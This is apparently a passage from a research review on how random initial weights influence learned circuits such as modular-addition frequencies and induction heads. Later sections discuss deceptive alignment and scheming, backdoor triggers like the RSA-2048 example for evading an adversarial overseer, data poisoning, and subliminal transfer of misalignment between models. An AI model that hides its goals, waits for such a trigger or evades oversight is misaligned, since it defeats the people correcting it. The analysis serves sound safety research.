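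However, with at least 59 random dimensions, the same method can place the tokens anywhere. It could just as easily arrange them in a square or a random scatter, so the circle is latent only in the sense that it can be selected for. Ding and colleagues also checked whether frequencies that looked more circular in the random embedding were more likely to survive, but the evidence was inconclusive.

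A circular representation of numbers is not enough to add them. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, they found no sign that modular addition was latent in the otherwise untouched network.

The strengths and phases of the random waves are better described as a head start. This head start is unusually easy to measure because anyone who knows that the task favours waves can calculate the waves' starting strengths without first training a network to find a mask.

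## Induction heads: a circuit that needs two parts at once

In modular addition, each frequency can start to grow independently of the others. In many circuits, the parts depend on each other more closely. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which language models use to continue patterns from earlier in a text. It needs two attention heads in different layers, and neither seems to help much without the other.

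Suppose the text so far is "red fox blue owl red". A good guess for the next word is "fox", because "fox" followed "red" last time. The circuit makes this guess in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "fox" now carries a mark meaning "preceded by red".
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* compares the final "red" with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at "fox" matches, so the head copies "fox" towards the output.

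The same procedure works for almost any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. It is a simple form of in-context learning, where a model learns from its input text without changing its weights.

Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues reported that it forms abruptly, early in training. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, they found that it appeared at the same time as a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in in-context learning.

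### Why gradient descent builds either head

The abrupt formation is puzzling because gradient descent strengthens a weight only if that lowers the loss. An induction head needs the marks to have something to match, and nothing reads the marks until an induction head exists, so it is not obvious why training would build either one.

Nanda and colleagues considered three answers in an appendix to their work on modular addition:

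- **Evolution:** one part is useful for some other reason and forms first, and the other part then develops around it.
- **Random walk:** noise in training moves the weights around until they happen to form a rough version of the circuit, which gradient descent then completes.
- **Lottery tickets:** the random network already contains faint, overlapping versions of many circuits. The gradients for useless ones average out to zero, while the gradients for useful ones add up.

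They tested the evolutionary answer by training a two-layer transformer on random tokens, with one stretch of each sequence repeated. The previous token doesn't help predict the next one unless an induction head uses it. The circuit formed anyway, so the evolutionary answer can't be the whole explanation. They also doubted that a random walk alone would be enough, because a working induction circuit takes up a tiny part of the space of possible weights.

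That left lottery tickets as their preferred explanation, although they called the evidence only suggestive and suspected that all three play a role. They argue that an untrained head attends about equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so its output contains a little of the previous token. In the example above, an equal blend is half "red" at "fox", a third "red" at "blue" and a quarter "red" at "owl". A later head that matched on "red" would slightly favour "fox" over the other two. It would favour the first "red" even more, so its guesses would be poor, but sharpening either head would then lower the loss a little.

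This is a much weaker claim than the name suggests. The random network has no head that marks predecessors and no head that reads such marks. It has only a slight tendency that training can amplify.

In ordinary text, the evolutionary answer is more plausible, because previous tokens are useful on their own. Knowing that "New" came before "York" helps predict "City". Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested the steps of the circuit separately while training language models. The step that links each token to its predecessor became usable before the matching step. When they moved selected examples to the start of training, without changing the overall training set, matching developed sooner.

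### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Checkpoints can show which part of a circuit appears first, but not which part delays the others. To find out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced chosen activations with the values a perfect component would produce and let everything else train as usual.

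Their transformer had two attention layers and no other internal layers. Its inputs were sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters are images of handwritten characters and the numbers are labels. The correct answer here is 0. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could get the answer only from earlier in the same sequence. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, because it had learned only to choose between the two labels present. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

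| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Marking, matching and copying | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Marking | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Marking and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
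| Marking and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Marking and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential |

When Singh and colleagues supplied marking and one of the other two components, the network learned the remaining one without a real plateau. They concluded that the sudden drop comes from three subcircuits that each form smoothly but have to develop together. Earlier researchers had mostly studied marking and matching, and often assumed that copying was easy.

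They illustrate this with a toy model whose output is a product of three learned quantities. If each quantity is a single number and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², and gradient descent changes *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*).

If *b* or *c* is exactly zero, *a* gets no gradient, which is the puzzle above. But random starting values are almost never exactly zero. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the product takes about 9 units of time to get halfway to its target. If they start at 0.01, it takes about 99. With *b* and *c* held fixed at 1, those times fall to about 0.6 and 0.7. So the starting values affect the time much more when the parts have to grow together than when the other parts are already in place.

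The subcircuits also explain some effects of the training data. The whole circuit took longer to form when Singh and colleagues increased either the number of character classes or the number of labels. More classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

### Which heads win

Many of the eight heads in the network's second layer became induction heads. Head 3 emerged first and ended up strongest. The network reached about 98% accuracy with Head 3 as the only active head in that layer, and also with Head 3 switched off and the other seven left on.

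Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same random starting weights with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each of the eight heads to see what each could do alone. Every head learned the task, but at different speeds and more slowly than all eight did together. Head 3 was the fastest, which suggests that it became dominant in the full network because it had started closest to a working solution.

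However, starting position didn't predict the order in which the other heads emerged. Head 1 was second to emerge in the full network but third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that Head 3's presence sped it up. They ran these comparisons from a single random initialization, so it is unclear how often the head that is fastest alone also emerges first in the full network.

Musat and colleagues studied this kind of interaction more directly. In their three-layer transformer, described earlier, which pair of heads won depended on starting values outside the pair as well as inside it.

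They attribute this to which layers the pairs share. The pair in layers 1 and 2 and the pair in layers 1 and 3 both use layer 1 to mark predecessors, so progress on one helps the other. The pair in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to mark predecessors, which conflicts with both. Their map of which pair wins from which starting values fits this explanation, because the boundary between winning pairs is sharp where the pairs conflict and gradual where they cooperate. But the map varies only two starting values in a very small network, and a large model has many more possible pairs.

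Musat and colleagues also describe the induction circuit as a winning ticket. In a two-layer version, they restricted training to four directions in weight space. Three make up the induction circuit, and the fourth stores memorised associations between tokens. The network learned in nearly the same way as it did without the restriction. This shows that the four directions are sufficient, but they come from the structure of the task and would be the same for any random start. The experiment does not test whether the circuit depends on particular starting values, as a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense does.

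The fourth direction matters because memorising is easier and happens first, leaving less error for the induction circuit to correct. Let *r* be the share of predictions that follow a rare token, which the network can't memorise, and let *v* be how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. Musat and colleagues proved that, once memorisation is complete, the induction circuit's gradient shrinks to approximately

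*r* + (1 − *r*)*v*

of its former size. With *r* at 10% and *v* at 20%, that is 28%. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears twice as often in a long sequence, the gradient roughly doubles. The same starting weights can therefore produce the circuit early or late, depending on the text.

### Formation in billion-parameter models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* looked for induction heads in checkpoints of three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion weights for each token. The circuits formed within roughly the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, but the available checkpoints limit the precision of these figures. For Pythia, the main comparison used no checkpoints between about 1 billion and 6 billion tokens, although a separate check found a head with a strong induction pattern at about 2 billion. OLMoE's earliest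 public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained the circuit.

For each head, the study divided the attention paid to the correct earlier position by the average paid to other positions. In the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, this ratio was 1.0 when the weights were still practically random, so the head showed no preference for the correct position. The ratio rose to 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens and 172 after 6.3 billion.

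The head had started to change well before that. By about 0.5 billion tokens, its output varied along the equivalent of 27 directions, up from two at the start. The head was therefore doing something more complicated before it began to copy. But this measure rises for many kinds of specialised head, so it does not show that the new activity was part of an induction circuit.

The heads that form the circuit also do not always keep the same function. The early and final circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had ratios of 165 and 156, which later fell to 3 and 1. Some heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Removing these no longer affected copying. But the two in OLMoE had switched to a related function, finding earlier occurrences of the current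 token. Removing one of them still lowered accuracy on the copying test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss for a model that scored only about 4% to 5%.

This makes it harder to trace a trained circuit back to the random weights. If an induction head joined the circuit late in training, its starting weights may have had little to do with why the circuit formed.

### Testing for partial progress

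The clamping experiments suggest that all the parts improve gradually, even while performance stays flat. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) proposes instead that the last parts of a circuit align together in one chance event, and that getting all but one of them right gives no benefit. If each of *K* missing parts has a chance *p* of aligning in a given attempt, the chance that they all do is *pᴷ*, so the expected wait grows exponentially with *K*.

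The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The noise in training explores the possible weights thoroughly enough for standard results about rare events to apply. Dong notes that nobody has proved this for transformers.
- Partial progress does not accumulate.
- The parts align independently of each other.

Dong tested the theory on a task where partial knowledge doesn't help. The network had to say whether an odd or even number of certain bits were ones, and it could only guess unless it used all of them. Some networks had already learned part of the solution. Networks with three bits left to find took a median of 4,550 steps when the full solution needed three bits, 6,225 when it needed four, and 5,412 when it needed five. As the theory predicts, the number of steps depended mainly on how many bits were missing.

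It is less clear that circuits in language models form this way. Dong mainly tested this by removing single heads from Pythia models at checkpoints where a capability was already present. In the 32 cases that could distinguish the theories, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the capability. If each part contributed an equal share, at least half should have remained.

This shows that the finished circuits need all their parts, but not that the parts formed all at once. An arch built one stone at a time still collapses without its keystone. The result also follows partly from the method, because Dong counted a head as part of a circuit only if removing it badly damaged the capability.

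Dong also points out that performance is almost perfectly flat before a circuit forms. But the product model used by Singh and colleagues has a flat stretch too. If all three numbers start at 0.1, they triple in the first 6.7 of the 9 units of time, while their product rises only from 0.001 to 0.027, so measuring only the product would miss most of the progress.

Some of Dong's other results fit gradual assembly better. In Pythia, the induction circuit reliably appeared about 1.24 times as far into training as the previous-token head. Using that ratio, fixed in advance, Dong predicted when the circuit would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. The previous-token head therefore forms early, and its timing predicts when the whole circuit will appear. Each additional part also seems to lengthen the wait by only about a quarter in real models, compared with more than elevenfold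 in the odd-or-even task. Dong concludes that real circuits do not form by blind search, and applies the all-or-nothing assumption only to the final step.

### The same capability from different random starts

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* used only one training run of each model, so it can't show how a different random initialization would have changed the results. This is a common limitation. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

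In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten Pythia training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence, which requires the same two kinds of head. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. The successful runs learned it at quite different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

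This is consistent with Dong's predictions, which relied on measurements made during training. The random initialization could determine when the previous-token head appears, which could determine when the circuit appears.

To find out what was missing just before a model succeeded, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could evidently already use the copied information and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart, so we can infer little from this about the random initial weights.

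In a related experiment on artificial data, adding attention heads helped a network learn, while making each head larger stopped helping beyond a certain size. We would expect this if each added head is another chance to start with useful initial weights.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads consistently began to appear between about 512 and 2,000 training steps in different runs of the same Pythia models, but their locations in the network differed considerably between runs.

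Some of this variation means very little. The heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so we should not expect head 5 in one run to match head 5 in another. A random seed often sets the order of the training text as well as the starting weights, so differences between runs may not come from the starting weights. The consistent timing is more informative, because it suggests that the architecture and the data largely determine whether and roughly when these heads form.

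Experiments that change the data support this more directly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained on stretches of only 4, 8 or 16 tokens did not develop induction heads. Their attention to the correct earlier token never rose clearly above what chance would produce. In a small Pythia model, Dong varied how much of the training text consisted of repeated passages. The circuit formed in none of 12 runs when the share was 26% or less, but in four out of five at 28%. (These runs used far less text than ordinary pretraining, so the threshold itself won't carry over.)

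### What the random weights contribute

At initialization, some heads have a faint tendency to attend and copy in useful ways. This can influence which heads form the circuit and how soon, and in small models perhaps whether it forms at all. But training builds most of the circuit. It has to make one head attend sharply to the previous token, make a second head match the current token against the information the first head wrote, and connect what the second head copies to the right output.

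Dong's experiments also suggest that the head start doesn't require unusually lucky starting values. After a small Pythia model had trained long enough on plain text, it could no longer develop the circuit when Dong added repeated passages. Resetting the query and key weights, which control where the heads attend, to new random values restored this ability in all six runs, while resetting the weights that control what the heads copy restored it in none. If the circuit had depended on a rare set of starting values, six new draws would probably not all have worked. The model seemed to lack heads that weren't already being used for something else.

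Random layers can also contain more than a faint tendency toward the circuit. When Zhong and Andreas trained only a transformer's embeddings, its frozen random heads showed a similar two-step pattern of attention, so the heads already contained a version of the circuit that training the embeddings could select. In ordinary training the heads change too, and in the billion-parameter models they kept changing after the circuit had formed. The starting weights may influence which heads do the copying first, but they have much less effect on which heads do it at the end.

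## The argument that a deceptive subnetwork could precede training

An induction head is useful during training and afterwards. Some researchers worry about circuits that would be equally useful during training but cause harm later. In 2021, Abram Demski argued that such circuits might already exist in a network's random weights.

### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term *deceptive alignment* for a model that pursues its training objective only as a means to some other goal. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* compares such a model to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating popping candy. The school punishes students for eating candy and lets them graduate once they seem to care about manners. A student who understands this will behave perfectly until graduation and then go back to eating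 candy.

Demski's essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, attributes a strict definition of deception to the researcher Evan Hubinger. Under this definition, a deceptively aligned model searches for ways to achieve an objective that differs from the training objective and extends over many rounds of training. It also understands the training process and cooperates with it to protect that objective. Demski often uses "deception" more loosely, for example to describe any system that seems aligned until it changes its behaviour at an opportune moment. The argument about random weights is much easier to defend under the loose definition.

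### Demski's argument

The argument compares the training that a developer actually carries out with a hypothetical alternative:

1. Call the actual training *T*.
2. Someone clever enough could design another training procedure, *T*′, that makes the network behave almost exactly the same on the examples in *T* but harmfully on certain others.
3. If training works by developing lottery tickets, the ticket that *T*′ would develop is already in the network when *T* begins.
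4. That ticket performs well on *T*, so nothing in *T* counts against it, and *T* may well develop it too.

Demski originally meant this as an argument against one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was.

The second step is sound, because attackers can already do something similar by poisoning training data. For example, they can add mislabeled photographs that all have a small sticker in one corner. The trained network then classifies ordinary photographs correctly but misclassifies those with the sticker. The third and fourth steps are much more doubtful.

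### Safety plans that assume a harmless start

Demski criticizes a kind of safety plan that resembles a proof by induction. If the network isn't deceptive at the start, and no training step can make it deceptive, it will never be deceptive. Demski argues that most such plans concentrate on the training steps and include little about the base case, the random network.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes one of these plans. A second system, the adversary, looks for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, and training penalises the model when the adversary finds one. This may not work on a model that is already deceptive. Such a model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary couldn't find them to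 test the model. The plan therefore aims to prevent deceptive models from arising, and its guarantee has to hold only along paths that training could take.

In one version of the plan, an earlier copy that the developers trust helps oversee the current model. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it searches the saved copies for the point where that behaviour began, and training restarts from just before that point. But if the behaviour was there at step zero, there is no earlier copy to restart from.

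Another group of plans relies on corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes researcher Paul Christiano's idea. An AI that only approximately shares its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve, so it would help to correct its own errors. The AI's initial preferences therefore don't have to be exactly right, but they must be close enough for this to work.

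In the comments on the essay, Demski restated the problem without lottery tickets. If a large network is in effect a collection of hypotheses, and training sorts through them to find a good one, then a network big enough to contain honest behaviour at the start may also be big enough to contain deceptive behaviour. Demski admitted that this version was a bit sloppy, and a commenter replied that the danger depends on how much deception it takes to subvert training. People who are very bad at lying gain nothing from it, so training might remove a faint tendency to deceive before it became useful. Demski agreed, but pointed out that this threshold varies between training methods, so anyone who proposes such a plan has to address it.

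### How much could exist by chance

One of these plans could fail before training begins only if the harmful function were already latent in the unmasked network. A function that appears only when a mask is applied doesn't affect the unmasked network's behavior, so it can't deceive an overseer or protect itself from training.

A circuit for modelling the training process is probably far too large to arise by chance, according to a rough calculation, though its size is hard to estimate. A network with 100 million neurons should contain one with a given property if a random neuron has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of having it, which is about the chance of 27 coin flips all coming up heads. A simple edge detector that needs nine weights to have the right signs is as likely as nine flips all coming up heads, so a large network should have many of them.

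The narrow transformer that learned to balance brackets perfectly had about 8,000 weights. Even if only 1% of them needed the right sign, the odds of all 80 having it at random initialization would be about one in 10²⁴. The true odds are better, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. But a deceptively aligned model in Hubinger's sense has to represent a goal, the training process, and the connection between behaving well now and achieving the goal later, which must be much more complicated than counting brackets.

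A randomly initialized network can be much smaller and still contain a deceptive subnetwork if we allow a mask, because the existence theorems apply to deceptive targets as much as to honest ones. But most of the information about the target is then in the mask. By a similarly loose standard, a rock contains deceptive agents, because there is some way to interpret its atoms as computing one.

### Whether ordinary training would develop it

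The fourth step of Demski's argument is that nothing in *T* counts against the harmful ticket. That may be true, but nothing in *T* need favour its harmful part either. Suppose that a network's output is

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*x*),

where *g* is the normal behaviour and *h* is a harmful addition that stays at zero on every example in *T*. If a weight *v* affects only *h*, and changing it slightly makes no difference on those examples, then ∂*L*/∂*v* = 0 throughout *T*. Training therefore leaves *v* at its random value, or shrinks it if there is weight decay. If weight decay removes 0.1% of *v* at each step, less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after 10,000 steps. *T*′ can turn *h* into something harmful because it includes examples that reward the harm.

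One commenter on Demski's essay made a similar point with an analogy. Someone could perhaps brainwash you to act normally until you heard a codeword and then become violent. In a sense, you already contain the "ticket" for this, but the ticket is just you, and you are not dangerous, because nobody has brainwashed you. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the worry, but thought it fitted less well with the tangent-space proposal, in which training chooses among functions that are all available at the start.

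However, gradient descent doesn't choose among those functions at random. In the linear approximation, every update is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) for examples *x* in *T*. If the *T* and *T*′ solutions agree on *T*, the difference between them is at right angles to all of those gradients, so training on *T* never moves the weights along that direction towards the harmful function, even though that function is available. A commenter on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also doubts that the tangent-space proposal applies to recent language models.

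A deceptively aligned model in the strict sense avoids this objection. It behaves well because it predicts that doing so will serve its hidden goal. The circuits that represent the goal and make the plans are therefore active during training, and gradient descent could strengthen them. But the model must already be able to predict what training rewards, which a random network can't do.

So the argument has a problem whether the initial subnetwork is a simple trigger or a full deceiver. A simple trigger might be partly there by chance, but ordinary training wouldn't develop it into anything harmful. A full deceiver is too complicated to be there at the start, although ordinary training might strengthen one if it were.

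### Whether honest or deceptive solutions are more common

The same commenter suggested that if random networks contain both benign and deceptive tickets, the benign ones might outnumber the deceptive ones, so that the network as a whole behaves well even though both kinds score equally well. Demski thought this could be a good answer to the base-case problem if the math worked out for a particular plan.

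*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues instead that many different goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, while only a few are the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it. It compares the training objective to the will of the Christian God. Jesus wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther wants to follow whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal obeys in order to get to heaven. People with all sorts of goals could share Pascal's reason for obeying, but very few sets of goals would make someone a Jesus or a Luther.

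*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this kind of reasoning, which it identifies as a central argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Trained networks often generalise well, but similar counting would suggest that they should fail on new examples, because far more of the functions that fit the training data go wrong elsewhere than generalise. Defenders of counting reply that we should count settings of the weights, not functions or goals. A simple solution leaves many weights free to take any value, so it can account for more of these settings than a large number of complicated solutions combined.

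*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates how likely a random draw of weights is to land in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays much the same. This probability fell during training, and it was lower for networks that had overfitted and for networks that the researchers had poisoned to generalise badly.

The poisoned networks resemble the product of *T*′, so this is some evidence that benign solutions are more common. The evidence is limited because the estimates may only correlate with the true probabilities, and because a network with a hidden goal may be simpler than one that has learned a list of wrong answers. The study also measured trained networks, so it doesn't show how common each kind of ticket is inside a randomly initialized one.

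Carlsmith's report estimates a chance of about 25% that baseline training methods would produce scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Scheming here means performing well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. This subjective estimate is about how training might end and doesn't require anything deceptive in the random weights.

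### Simple features form first

Another reply to Demski's argument is that a model might eventually come to represent its own training and deceive its developers, but not in the first steps of training. Early on, gradient descent mostly develops simple features that help on many examples and take only a few steps to build, such as edge detectors, and these influence what the network learns next. On this view, the argument also singles out deception, even though early gradients could strengthen a huge range of other things just as easily.

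Some researchers doubt that a preference for simple solutions would keep deceptive ones out. The simplest program that predicts a large amount of data about the world probably contains a model of the world, which would include the training process.

This objection applies mainly to late training, while the base case concerns only the start. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues that training favours deception, but its analysis starts with a model that already pursues objectives and has some idea of what training rewards. It suggests that a language model could learn about training just by predicting text about gradient descent. In its numerical illustration, the model becomes deceptive at step 125, once it knows enough about its environment and is capable enough to succeed. In this report's terms, training constructs the deception, though it may do so without anyone intending it.

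The base case therefore seems safe for a network with random weights. It is less safe for a plan that starts from a pretrained model, which may already have learned a lot about how developers train models. Anyone using these plans also has to show that later training steps don't produce deception, which is the harder part if the essay is right.

### A head start for some later goals

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of Demski's argument, that the random weights could influence which goals a model develops even if they contain no deceptive circuit.

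Modular addition shows how this could happen. Small differences in the random initial weights help decide which of the interchangeable frequencies survive training. Two goals that lead to the same actions on every training example also produce the same loss, so a slight initial advantage might decide which one the model learns, even though they would lead to very different behavior in new situations.

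The random initial weights could also affect a network's final goals indirectly, by influencing which rules it learns first. Early in training, a network may learn rough rules that happen to work, such as "avoid sudden changes in speed" instead of "don't crash". Once those rules perform well, little error remains to push the network toward anything more accurate, and later planning may develop around them.

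The best reply is that the data may matter far more than the random start. Previous-token heads appeared at similar times across runs of the same language model, and the heads in an induction circuit kept changing after it had formed. If the same rough rules form in every run, the starting weights make little difference to the goals that follow. Frequencies are also an imperfect comparison, because networks that use different frequencies still give the same answers to new sums.

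Researchers could test the weaker version by training many networks on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights, and comparing how the networks behave in situations unlike those in training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes a related measurement, an estimate of the share of random starts that lead to a given behaviour after training. If only some starts led to harmful behaviour, developers might avoid it by drawing new starting weights. Redrawing them would not help if nearly every random network contained the harmful ticket, as the original argument implies.

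## Unwanted traits that depend on the starting weights

Researchers mostly study unwanted traits through fine-tuning, because testing many random starts would require pretraining a language model many times. "Starting weights" can then mean either the random values before any training or the pretrained values before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning experiments provide little evidence about the random values. For example, a model that talks like a pirate after fine-tuning on a few pirate stories is probably using what it learned about pirates in pretraining.

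### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Make a *teacher* from a language model, either by telling it that it loves owls or by fine-tuning it to prefer them.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
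3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student then names owls more often than the original model did. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replicated this effect with cats, using the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers, compared with 91.1% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored cats and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

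More worrying traits can spread in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found that numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher could make a student misaligned. But they did not find transfer between independently initialized models.

They also studied the effect in a small digit classifier, where the teacher and student start from the same random weights. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs, but its extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on digit images or labels.

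*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55.3% of digits correctly on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. In a similar network with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues measured 75.2% when teacher and student started with the same random weights and 9.5% when they did not.

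### One step from the same weights

To explain why the shared start matters, Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small training step, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make it worse at the teacher's task.

Let θ₀ be the shared weights and *L* the loss on the teacher's task. The teacher's step is Δ = −ε∇*L*(θ₀). Let *J* be the matrix of rates at which the matched outputs change as each weight increases. After the teacher's step, its matched outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student minimises the squared difference, gradient descent moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two steps is

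Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never against it.

Suppose the teacher raises one weight by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.1, and the student has to match a single output, the sum of the two weights. The teacher's output rises by 0.2, so the student can match it by raising both weights by 0.1. This moves the second weight the wrong way, but the student still gets a fifth of the teacher's improvement.

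When the teacher and student have different starting weights, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's task, and the student's training mostly corrects those differences. In the digit classifier, training also never changes the weights that lead into the student's digit outputs, so they keep their random starting values. The teacher's hidden layers were trained with digit-output weights that started at the same values as the student's. With a different random start, the student's digit-output weights would be unrelated to the teacher's, so even a perfect copy of the teacher's hidden layers would help it little.

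The theorem covers only one step, but Kitkana and Arora found that a slight alignment lasts throughout training. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly towards better digit classification. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. The researchers also tried removing this component whenever it was positive. The student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, so a very weak bias can evidently add up over many steps.

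Starting with the same weights does not guarantee strong transfer, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, also tested ordinary networks and found that the student did worse if the teacher had moved too far from their shared weights. Transfer also depends on which outputs the student matches. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student matched only its outputs for digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks passed on almost none.

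### Where the teacher's trait comes from

The digit experiment is not evidence that the random weights already contained a digit classifier. The teacher learned to classify digits from labelled images, and the student performed at chance before it learned from the teacher. The theorem also applies to whatever task the teacher learns, so if the teacher had learned to label every 3 as an 8, the student, starting from the same random weights, would have tended towards that mistake.

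A shared random start makes the teacher's update useful to the student without containing the trait that the update produces. Similarly, the directions "two blocks north and one block east" lead to a bakery only from the right corner, but the bakery isn't at that corner.

Pretraining contributes more in the language-model experiments. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns to add a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers used to train the student, the preference barely transferred.

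For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector to the original Qwen model never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred to a student. Students could learn even random vectors, but only meaningful ones produced a recognisable trait. Subliminal learning therefore seems to select and strengthen preferences that the pretrained model can already express, though pretraining may have built the structure behind them.

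### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models to test whether a preference can transfer between models that began with different weights. This should never happen if a shared random start is essential. The paper counted a student as showing clear transfer if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the share of students that passed this test and the median gain among them, in percentage points.

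| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random start only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or pretraining text (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so a shared random start isn't necessary. It helped in Pythia, but in OLMo, models that shared only their random start did no better than models that shared neither. The largest effects by far came from sharing the pretrained weights themselves. (The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long fine-tuning that also made the students worse at predicting text.)

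Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws with the same overall frequencies but no meaningful order. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that shared starting weights are necessary because the teacher acts much like a random network when it generates data, so only a student with the same internal links between traits and outputs can recover the trait. That may explain some of the advantage of shared starting weights, but Pythia's results suggest that much simpler patterns, such as number frequencies, can also transmit a trait.

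The number lists also transferred little of the preference when teacher and student started from the same early Pythia checkpoint, even though the teachers had learned it almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply only with checkpoints from later in pretraining. By mixing checkpoints, the researchers found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. So in these models, pretraining has to build much of what subliminal learning uses.

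The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) studied LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small adjustment to add to them. Transfer was strongest for medium-sized adjustments and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% without one. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained every weight of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

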